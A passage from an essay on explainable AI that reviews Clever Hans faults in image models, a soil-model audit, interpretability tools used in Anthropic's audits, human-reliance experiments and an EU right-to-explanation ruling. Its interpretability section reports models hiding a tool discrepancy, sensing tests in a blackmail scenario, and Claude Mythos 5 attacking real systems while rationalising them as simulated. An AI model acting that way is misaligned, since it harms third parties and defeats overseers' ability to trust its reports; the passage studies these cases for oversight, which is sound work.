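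According to BiLRP, PubMedCLIP treated two Covid-19 X-rays as similar largely because both had writing on them. Kauffmann and colleagues infer that the writing also explains the false alarms. This is plausible, but the two collections also differ in other ways, and the main results don't include a test with the writing removed. A developer could also have found the false alarms by calculating accuracy separately for each source. BiLRP is more useful when nobody has recorded where the images came from.

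The researchers tested their inference more thoroughly with CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on pictures and captions from the internet. They used it to tell eight kinds of truck apart. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. When the researchers put a logo on every picture, so that it no longer distinguished one kind of truck from another, CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. For two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, BiLRP had highlighted the truck itself. As the explanations had indicated, the logos affected these models less, lowering their accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

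Explanations revealed a different weakness in software that checks factory products. A simple detector called D2Neighbors compares each photograph with photographs of faultless products and raises an alarm if the difference is large. The explanations showed that part of this difference came from very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a program for shrinking the photographs that smooths out such detail, the detector missed 26% of defects instead of 4%, even though the picture quality had improved.

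They also altered the model in both cases, removing the parts of an early layer in CLIP that responded most strongly to text and making the defect detectors blur every photograph before analysing it. The table shows accuracy for the trucks and the F1 score for the defects. The F1 score is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with missed defects and false alarms. PatchCore is a more advanced detector.

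| Model | Change to the pictures | Before the change | After the change | After the change, with the model repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | A logo on every truck | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| D2Neighbors | Smoother shrinking | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | Smoother shrinking | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

This is the strongest evidence in any of these inspections, because the researchers tested the same inference from two directions. But they chose the changes after the explanations had revealed where the models were weak, so the figures don't measure how often a factory would meet the problem. They also used only the five of 15 product types on which D2Neighbors scored above 0.9. A version of CLIP that responds less to text might also do worse on a task that involves reading signs.

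The results for fish are harder to interpret. CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins all responded to the people in the pictures and hardly at all to the fish. When the researchers kept only pictures with people, the accuracy of Barlow Twins fell from 83.1% to 75.6%. The accuracy of an ordinary classifier trained on labels also fell, from 86.2% to 84.2%, so the pictures with people may simply be somewhat harder to classify.

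Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these faults more to the training methods than to the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, so it benefits from any text in a picture. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is likely to appear in both. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers compared finished models that differed in several respects. Training two models that differ only in how they crop the pictures would test it.

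They also say they are the first to show Clever Hans effects in models that learn without labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported such effects, at least in some cases, in every detector it examined. The newer study mainly adds general-purpose image models, on which many other systems depend. Pahde and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, have since found and reduced similar faults in models for four medical datasets, some with planted cues and some with natural ones.

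### The soil model

HYPERVIEW was a competition to estimate the phosphorus, potassium, magnesium and acidity of soil from aerial images. An aircraft photographed fields in 150 narrow bands of visible and near-infrared light, and a laboratory analysed 12 soil samples from each parcel. About 50 teams actively took part. The winning model, EAGLEEYES, calculates 1,200 features from each image and passes them to four *random forests*, one for each soil property. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.

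The winning model was due to go on the satellite INTUITION-1 but first had to pass an evaluation. In *Red Teaming Models for Hyperspectral Image Analysis Using Explainable AI*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) inspected it with SHAP. This was RED work in Biecek and Samek's sense, and Biecek was one of the researchers.

The inspection began with ordinary plots of the predictions against the laboratory's measurements. Without any explanation method, these plots showed the model's main weakness, which was that 90% of its predictions fell within a narrow range. As a result, the model made large errors on fields with unusual soil.

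SHAP showed that the model relied mainly on fewer than 1% of the features, particularly those that measure how brightness changes from one band to the next. In the phosphorus model, the contribution of the most important feature peaked at a feature value of 2 and then levelled off. The plot for a less important feature suggested that the model had memorised a few unusual samples. The researchers concluded that relying on so few features probably caused the narrow predictions.

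They then trained new models on only the most important features. The table gives the average size of the errors for the version with 1,200 features.

| Soil property | All 1,200 features | Three features | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus | 22.6 | 23.3 | 3% |
| Potassium | 48.4 | 48.7 | 1% |
| Magnesium | 31.3 | 32.6 | 4% |
| Acidity (pH) | 0.206 | 0.213 | 4% |

Three other versions of the model gave similar results, with errors at most 5% larger. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that a statistical test confirmed that the small models performed about as well as the full ones, but a test that finds no difference doesn't prove there is none. The table is more convincing because it shows that any loss is small.

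The retraining shows that three features are nearly enough, but not that SHAP was needed to find them. Neighbouring bands often carry similar information, so many other sets of three might have worked too, and the researchers report no comparison with randomly chosen features. They acknowledge that more common ways of ranking features give similar insights.

The retraining also doesn't test the researchers' explanation for the narrow predictions. If the pictures contain little information about phosphorus, a model keeps its errors small by predicting values close to the average, however many features it uses. The measurements themselves were concentrated, with fewer than 5% outliers. To test their explanation, the researchers would have had to make the model use more features and see whether its predictions spread out, but they tested a model with fewer features.

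The researchers also used SHAP to investigate why the model had overestimated some fields and underestimated others, but it didn't give them an answer. A developer who wanted to repair the model would have cared most about this question. The researchers report in an appendix that the same features appeared in the good and bad predictions, in a different order, and that they could learn nothing about the model in general from single cases.

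The redundant features probably weren't a fault. Calculating 1,197 features for a gain of a few per cent is wasteful on a satellite, which has little computing power, but the extra features didn't make the predictions worse. The copyright tag was a fault because it had nothing to do with horses and would be missing from other pictures. Nothing in the soil study suggests that the three features are unrelated to the soil. Depending on only three could be risky if part of the camera deteriorated, and a test with distorted bands could measure that risk. The inspection led to a smaller model but didn't fix the weakness in the original plots.

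### Reading a language model before release

The most detailed accounts of interpretability in audits of released language models come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that several methods of examining the model's activations were practical tools in the assessment. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a newer tool that the company's interpretability researchers used in the same audit.

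A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models. One receives an activation from the model under study and writes a description of it. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train the two together and measure how well they do:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the rebuilt one and *h̄* is the average activation. The result is 1 if the rebuilt activations match the originals exactly and 0 if they are no closer to them than the average is. The autoencoders in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

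Anthropic presents the tool as an advance because only trained researchers can interpret the output of earlier tools. However, the training doesn't directly reward a description for being true. The descriptions often contain false details, such as one that mentions a Korean chronicle that doesn't appear in the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Claims were more reliable when they were about broad themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred at several points in a text. People can read a RED explanation in plain English more easily than a list of components, but they are also more likely to believe it when it is wrong.

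The researchers used the tool to investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five conversations with five different languages, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming answer well in advance and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

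Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a mistake in the training data. They thought someone might have translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, so that the model learned to guess a user's native language from faint clues. They searched the data and found such examples. This supports the idea well, because the search could easily have found nothing. Removing the faulty examples, retraining the model and checking whether the fault disappears would be more conclusive, but they report no such experiment. The cause also wasn't in the descriptions. People worked it out, and might have done so from the strange answers alone.

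In another case, the model had to use a calculation tool for an arithmetic problem, and the testers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it used the tool. They mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, which the researchers read as a sign that it had registered the conflict without planning to deceive. A second method, which uses gradients to estimate how much each internal component contributed, also pointed to an early calculation of a number ending in 91. This agreement is useful, but both methods only read the calculation without changing it.

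The researchers did change activations in a simpler test. The model's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and when a user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited a description so that even numbers earned a penalty. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations at a single point. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change of the same kind. A similar edit to make the model rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit" worked only about half the time.

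They also looked for cases in which a model behaves well because it suspects a test. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but the tool's descriptions called the situation "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can check this against what the model really represented, so the researchers made test scenarios more realistic, and the descriptions mentioned tests less often, as expected. This supports using the tool as a rough measure across many conversations, but it doesn't prove that the model refrained from blackmail because it suspected a test.

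### Investigating an incident

After an incident, investigators know what the model did but not why. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of several security exercises in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them one. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and it carried on.

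In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later decided that the models' own statements didn't justify such strong claims. Its investigators used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that Claude Mythos 5 represented its surroundings differently from how it described them.

Anthropic examined 234 actions during which the model referred to a simulation. In 44 of them (19%), the descriptions of its activations indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic also used another tool to look for activations typical of words such as "probably" and "perhaps". These activations appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. Anthropic concludes only that the results "weakly" suggest a mismatch. The 19% is particularly hard to judge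 without knowing how often the same signal appears when a model really is in a simulation.

The investigators also found signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions. According to one description, the model was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic suggests that this description may only summarise the model's text, because the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated.

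The tests that changed what the model saw were more informative. When separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 saw the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1% of its actions. The investigators then replayed the incident from a point just before the model committed to a harmful plan. With stronger evidence that the target was real, the model stated that it was real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it continued about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated unambiguously that the system was on the public internet.

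These replays don't require anyone to interpret an activation. They show that the model could recognise the evidence, but that doing so usually didn't stop it. Even so, Anthropic most trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience with those. This preference is odd, given that Anthropic had relied too much on the written reasoning in July. Replays have weaknesses too, since the investigators had to simulate some of the surroundings, but a comparison between two conditions is easier to check than a single description.

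The investigation found no single root cause in the training. Adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This is evidence that the exercises can help, but it doesn't establish that a lack of them caused the incident.

### Inspections that nobody publishes

Every inspection described here found something, which is partly why it was published. A team that studies hundreds of heat maps and learns nothing has little to publish, and a company has little reason to announce that its tools missed a fault. If 20 teams inspect their models and two find a serious problem, readers may see only those two reports. Case reports can prove that explanations sometimes expose natural faults, but they can't provide a success rate.

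Researchers also choose which heat maps to print and which examples to discuss in a paper, and the striking ones make the best illustrations. SpRAy reduces this selection bias for people inspecting a model, because it sorts all the maps for a class, but readers still see only the maps chosen for the paper.

The investigators often built the tools they used. Samek co-wrote both the horse study and the study of models without labels, and both used methods from his own circle of researchers. Anthropic examined its own models with its own autoencoders. Zaigrajew and colleagues used a method from elsewhere, but three of the seven had helped write the paper that introduced the HYPERVIEW competition. People who invent a tool want it to succeed and know its quirks better than an engineer at a hospital or a bank would, so their success is weak evidence of what that engineer would achieve.

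Editing the data protects against some of this. Anyone with the horse classifier can paste the tag into another picture and see whether the prediction changes, even if they don't trust heat maps. A description of an activation inside Claude is much harder for outsiders to check, because they have neither the activations nor the tool trained on them. Anthropic has released versions of the tool for open models, so others can test the method but not the findings about Claude.

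Some failures do become public. Zaigrajew and colleagues reported that SHAP couldn't explain the worst errors, and Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so someone other than the developer can check the conclusions. To estimate how often such inspections fail, METR or another outsider would also have to inspect models that have caused no incident, and publish the results even when it finds nothing.

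## Experiments on people who receive or write explanations

An investigator who doubts a heat map can edit the picture and run the model again, but a doctor with a patient waiting usually can't, and someone refused a loan has no access to the model. The doctor and the borrower have to decide from the prediction, the explanation and what they already know. Only experiments on people can show whether explanations help them. Such experiments are rare, but a few are large enough to be informative. Researchers have also tested the developers who write explanations for others.

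### Trust and good decisions

Researchers mostly judge BLUE explanations by four measures: trust, perceived understanding, decision accuracy and overreliance. They use questionnaires to ask people how much they trust the system and how well they think they understand it. Some researchers also test understanding with questions that have right answers. They measure accuracy and overreliance from people's decisions. Accuracy is the share of cases people get right, and overreliance is following the model's advice when it is wrong.

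An explanation can raise trust and still make decisions worse. Suppose people choose between two options, such as granting or refusing a loan, and a model gives the right advice in a share *a* of the cases. People accept a share *p* of the right advice and a share *q* of the wrong advice. Their accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy}=a\,p+(1-a)(1-q)$$

The first term is the right advice they accept, and the second is the wrong advice they reject. Suppose the invented lender's model is right 80% of the time, and the lender's loan officers work first without explanations and then with them.

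| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 80% |
| Agreement with the model | 78% | 88% |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 76% |

The officers agree with the model much more often, and would probably say they trust it more, but they make slightly worse decisions. By the same formula, if an explanation had made them accept 10 percentage points more of all advice, right or wrong, their accuracy would have risen by six points, because most of the advice was right. Decisions in an experiment can therefore improve just because people accept more advice.

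*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the experiment included only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so anyone who followed the advice more often was bound to do better. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and recommend testing wrong advice too.

In a better design, people give their own answer before they see the model's. Researchers can then count how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right reject wrong advice. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who trusted the system more switched to correct advice more often but rejected wrong advice less often. Explanations increased overreliance in the experiment, which the researchers think was partly due to greater trust and a stronger sense of understanding. Participants who scored higher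 on an objective measure of understanding, however, performed better. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a sense of understanding and actual understanding have different effects.

*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* offers a reason for overreliance. An explanation condenses the evidence into a few digestible pieces, and people then look for more evidence that fits the model's answer. Someone in a hurry may never consider another answer. If so, requiring people to commit to their own answer before they see the advice should help, and the paper cites evidence that this can reduce overreliance.

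The amount of persuasive material may matter too. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compares several forms of AI assistance for people who had to label items correctly. When the model was wrong and people saw its evidence, reasoning and judgements, their odds of choosing the right label were less than half of what they were without assistance. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone would then be right about 52% of the time. Showing judgements with a confidence score also reduced the odds significantly, but by less. People did somewhat worse than without help when the assistance included only the model's overall judgement, or no judgement at all, but the difference could have been due to chance.

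### A biased model in the hospital

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment on this problem, a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

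The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI and got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. They then assessed six patients with AI predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the regions that most influenced each prediction. The table shows how accuracy changed from 73.0%, in percentage points.

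| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented it as a model for pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

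The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit. Jabbour and colleagues' conclusion that explanations "did not mitigate this harmful effect" is therefore a little too strong. But even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

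These heat maps correctly showed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image, as a RED explanation should, and a developer with a hundred of them might have found the fault. Each clinician saw three, each for a different patient, while trying to make a diagnosis. In Sarah Jabbour's account, clinicians have to understand what an explanation communicates as well as the explanation itself. They may also have read the highlighted area as a hint about where to look, although the published figures aren't enough to tell whether they did.

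The experiment's conditions were harsher than those in most hospitals, because half of the predictions came from biased models and participants could not examine the patient or ask a colleague. The harm in practice may therefore be smaller, but heat maps are still not a safeguard. A hospital that relies on its doctors to notice a biased model is asking them to debug it without the necessary tools or time.

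### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

A heat map can show a doctor which parts of a picture influenced a model's diagnosis, but not which features the model detected there. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built to provide both. Fourteen dermatologists marked and named the features that mattered in 3,611 pictures of melanomas and harmless moles, and the researchers trained the model to recognise the same features, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge. The model diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two such features, and gave the doctor their names and outlines of where they were.

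In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed pictures first on their own, then with the model's predictions, and finally with both predictions and explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that they diagnosed correctly.

| | Alone | With predictions | With explanations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
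| Agreement when the model was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The predictions clearly improved accuracy, but the explanations added less than a point, which was not statistically significant. The clinicians' trust in the model rose by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. They also agreed more often with wrong predictions, though that increase could be due to chance. The researchers describe the model as trustworthy and see the extra trust as a step towards its use in clinics. The extra trust would be a better argument for using the model if the clinicians had also become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

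In the last phase, the clinicians could see whether the model's prediction was certain. Their average trust score was 6.95 when it was certain and 6.96 when it wasn't. This suggests that their trust didn't respond to quality, since it should have been lower when the prediction was uncertain.

The benefit also varied with experience. Clinicians who took part in scientific discussions about skin imaging gained the most from explanations. Those who rarely used the technique had been the most accurate group with predictions alone, and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. Perhaps only a specialist can tell whether the black dots are really there. However, the correlation with experience was weak and did not appear in the next study.

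*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested 76 dermatologists with an improved model. The dermatologists saw only the explanation that the model was most confident about, and were asked only for a diagnosis. This time balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with predictions to 82.7% with explanations, a significant difference. With 16 pictures per dermatologist, the gain is a little under half an extra correct diagnosis each. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

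Fewer explanations may have helped, since *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review, found studies in which several explanations at once increased people's mental effort. But some of the gain could also come from practice or from a second look, because every dermatologist saw the pictures first with plain predictions and then, at least two weeks later, in the same order with explanations. The researchers reply that doctors remember medical images poorly, but their evidence comes from radiology, and someone can benefit from practice without remembering the pictures. The researchers could have separated the effect of the explanations from that of seeing the pictures twice if half of the dermatologists had started with the explanations.

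In the 2024 version, a fixed rule determined the diagnosis from the named features. To make the model more accurate, the researchers then added a separate output for the diagnosis, which learned from pictures without any marked features. The named features may still be in the picture, but the diagnosis no longer has to depend on them. The explanation that helped dermatologists more may therefore describe less faithfully how the model decided. That may be acceptable to a dermatologist who only wants a second opinion, but the same explanation could mislead a developer who used it to search for faults.

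### Other experiments and meta-analyses

Experiments differ in their tasks, models and participants, so a meta-analysis, which combines many of them, is a better guide to the usual effect than any single experiment. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), which covers experiments with 4,589 participants in total, is the most useful recent one because it separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. People given predictions and explanations did better than people with no support, but only slightly better than people given predictions alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference. In an earlier version limited to classification tasks, Haag (2025) also concluded that explanations were not the decisive reason for the improvement.

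Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so even the small average gain may be an overestimate. In medicine, the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% when they also had saliency maps. Much as in the first dermatology study, the predictions improved accuracy and the explanations added little.

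Explanations clearly helped in some experiments, despite the average result. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 lay people online to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. They randomly gave participants no AI, a prediction, or a prediction with an explanation, and found that explanations improved performance. The material was text, so an explanation could draw attention to words that anyone can check against the report, whereas checking whether a patch of an X-ray looks like pneumonia requires training.

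*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* mentions a study in which the AI gave both right and wrong recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. The review found that people's trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. In three of those 11, some people still relied too much on the AI or looked for confirmation of their existing beliefs, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

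Explanations may also help people decide when to let the model take over. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments with experts in the task's field, who had a financial incentive to do well. Those who first received an explanation of how the AI generally made its predictions judged their own ability more accurately, and they handed tasks to the AI more often and more effectively. This kind of explanation comes before any particular case, so readers can take time over it and don't have to accept or reject an answer already on the screen.

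Explanations seem to work best when readers can check them against something they understand. That would account for the results with radiology reports and perhaps those with experienced dermatologists, but the pattern comes from only a few studies, and the meta-analysis found no type of explanation that was reliably better. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also concludes that the right kind of support depends on the task, and recommends measuring both how much people trust the AI and whether they recover from its errors. Most experiments don't tell participants whether their decisions were right, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show whether a doctor would learn when to ignore a model after using it for a year.

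### Developers who write for patients

In the experiments described so far, researchers designed the explanations with some care. In companies, the people who built the model often have to do this. Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested how well such people explain models in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, which reports two experiments with 194 graduate students on a course about building machine learning systems. Of these students, 63% had worked as data scientists, counting internships and research, and 51% had similar experience in software engineering.

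The task concerned a cheap device that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics or patients' homes. It grades the disease from 0 to 4 using a picture of the eye and the patient's age and gender. The participants received a trained model and had to write an account of the whole device, such as a handbook, and an explanation of a single result. They had about eight hours for this, after lectures and a laboratory class on explanation methods.

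In the first experiment, 124 participants worked under one of six versions of a policy and assessed their own compliance. Some versions were a single sentence, and others added detailed requirements. Each version gave its purpose as better collaboration between people and AI, gave it as human dignity, or gave no purpose. In the second experiment, the other 70 participants all had the detailed version, and their grades depended on compliance. They knew the handbook was for nurses and volunteers and the single result was for patients.

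The wording of the policy made hardly any difference. Participants reported the model's accuracy whether or not the policy required it, and rarely named the organisation responsible for the device even though the policy's first sentence required it. Many said that they had complied when they plainly hadn't. Grading worked better, raising compliance with almost every requirement. Even then, only 20% stated which personal data the device had used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm. Across both experiments, only four explanations of a single result met the required reading level, that of a 13- or 14-year-old.

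The quality of the explanations improved much less than compliance. Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of the solutions would make sense only to someone who knew machine learning. Almost every explanation of a single result in the first experiment marked parts of the eye picture, using tools such as LIME, and nearly half of the explanations didn't say what the marks meant. Some writers offered patients a confusion matrix, which is a table of a model's right and wrong answers. Unexplained medical terms such as "microaneurysms" appeared in 22% of the explanations for patients. Two-thirds of the solutions ignored how people would use the device, for example by not telling patients what to do next. This was the only fault that became significantly less common with grading.

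The experiments isolate the effect of wording better than the effect of grading. The two groups took the course in different semesters, and the second group also learned who its readers were. If anything, knowing the readers should have made the second group's explanations better suited to patients, which makes the lack of improvement more discouraging. A more serious limitation is that the researchers judged the explanations themselves. They had interviewed doctors and patients and attended diabetes conferences, but no nurse or patient tried to use the explanations, so the 88% figure is an expert estimate of how many would fail. The participants also had no doctor to ask, whereas a team in a medical company normally would.

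Some participants did write well for patients, given the same lessons and the same eight hours. One told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition, described what was happening in the retina and urged a visit to an eye specialist, but wrote nothing about the model. The clinicians Nahar and colleagues consulted wanted roughly this, plus the personal data the device had used and a number to call with any doubts. Even the better solutions contained more than the clinicians wanted, such as instructions for reading a marked-up picture. Patients also tend to ask whether a model was involved, what data it used and whether an outsider has audited it.

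This is good evidence for separating the two kinds of explanation, as Biecek and Samek do. When people with RED skills had to write a BLUE explanation, most wrote a RED one, and a policy that told them to use plain language didn't change that. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake in lending. Its example of an incoherent explanation is a SHAP explanation sent to a refused applicant with no technical training. It also warns that detail a developer finds useful can overwhelm an end user.

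Developers should still have a part in BLUE explanations. Someone who writes well but doesn't understand the model may write a clear but false letter, and the developer is the person most likely to notice. A sensible division of labour is for the developer to establish what is true of the model, for someone who knows the readers to write the text, and for both to try it on a few of those readers. Nahar and colleagues also suggest training developers as medical schools train doctors, who practise on actors playing patients, but they haven't tested whether that works.

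### Developers who read explanations

Biecek and Samek wrote only that user studies are "not always necessary or useful". A patient's opinion of a debugging tool is indeed worthless, but the tool's users are developers. Since Biecek and Samek also judge a method by its measurable benefit to its reader, the tool's inventor still has to find out whether developers can use it.

Technical training does not guarantee that people can understand explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used SHAP and a tool for displaying a simpler kind of model. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. The RED column of the original table assumes that these readers can handle complicated explanations. The result resembles what happened to the clinicians,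 but a developer who misreads a plot may release a faulty model to thousands of people.

Nahar and colleagues saw some of the same problems. One participant printed the SHAP values for only the top row of pixels, as a bare list of numbers. Another attributed a diagnosis to "image_embedding_973", one of the many numbers the network computes from the picture. Even an expert could learn nothing from these explanations. Such failures were uncommon, affecting about 7% of the explanations of single results and 12% of the accounts of the whole device, and most participants could run the software competently. But the assignment didn't test whether they could draw the right conclusions from its output, which is harder than running it.

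The inventors of a method cannot judge this for themselves either. Suh and colleagues cite evidence that experts can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand explanation methods they helped design.

Some RED work does not need human participants. A test of faithfulness compares an explanation with the model. If a program reads the explanations and checks each suspected fault, researchers can count the faults it confirms. A paper does need participants if it claims that a tool helps developers understand or repair a model. Researchers can then plant faults and count the developers' correct verdicts and successful repairs. Asking developers whether they liked the tool would repeat the mistake of the trust studies.

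Such studies needn't be as hard to arrange as Biecek and Samek's complaint about reviewers suggests. Graduate students are the easiest participants for a university to recruit, and they are close to the intended readers of a debugging tool. The 194 in Nahar and colleagues' experiments together spent about 1,550 hours on them as part of their coursework.

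## Legal duties to explain and conflicts of interest

The students in Nahar and colleagues' experiments wrote explanations for a course. The law may require a company that refuses someone a loan to explain why, but the company may have reasons to reveal as little as possible. European Union law contains several such duties, each owed to a different recipient. A leading judgment on what explanation affected people are owed arose from a case about a phone contract for €10 a month.

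### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a woman, called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to this information when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means.

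Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told CK enough by saying that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. An Austrian court rejected this argument in 2019. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had met its legal duty, although the company had told CK nothing new.

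CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

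The Vienna court had good reason to want to check the information Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK. That information described her credit as very good, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court asked the EU's highest court what an explanation has to contain.

### What the company had to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person in CK's position has "a genuine right to an explanation". The company has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets her understand which of her personal data it used. The description has to be concise and in plain language, even if the calculation is complicated. The Court derived these requirements from the purpose of the right, which is to help people contest automated decisions, as the GDPR allows. CK could hardly contest a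 decision without understanding the reasons for it.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is short or intelligible. The expert's list would have given a BLUE reader a RED explanation, which an engineer could have used to recalculate the score but most customers could not. As a simpler option, the Court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual, the kind of explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed for automated decisions in 2017. It has the limits that Günther and colleagues described, so CK could still draw the wrong conclusions from it.

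The words "actually applied" rule out a merely plausible explanation. If the Vienna court confirms that the real assessment differed from the one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the real one. The judgment therefore requires a BLUE explanation to be faithful as well as simple.

It is less helpful on how CK could check whether an explanation is faithful. She has a separate right to see her personal data and check that they are correct. But the Court did not require the company to give her enough detail to recalculate the score, so she may have to trust the explanation or ask someone with more access to examine it.

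### Trade secrets

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Austrian law normally denied people access to information about automated decisions if this would reveal such a secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a country may not settle the question in advance, because the interests have to be weighed in each case.

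A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. It can withhold some of the material, but protecting the secret must not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

This procedure adds a second reader, a judge, who may get the formula while CK gets a few plain sentences. However, the judge's task is to decide what CK may see, not to search the model for faults, and the Vienna court needed an expert even to say what the company should disclose. The procedure is also so slow that few people would pursue it over a phone contract. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the answer from the Court of Justice, and the Vienna court still had to apply that answer to her case.

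### Two duties in the AI Act

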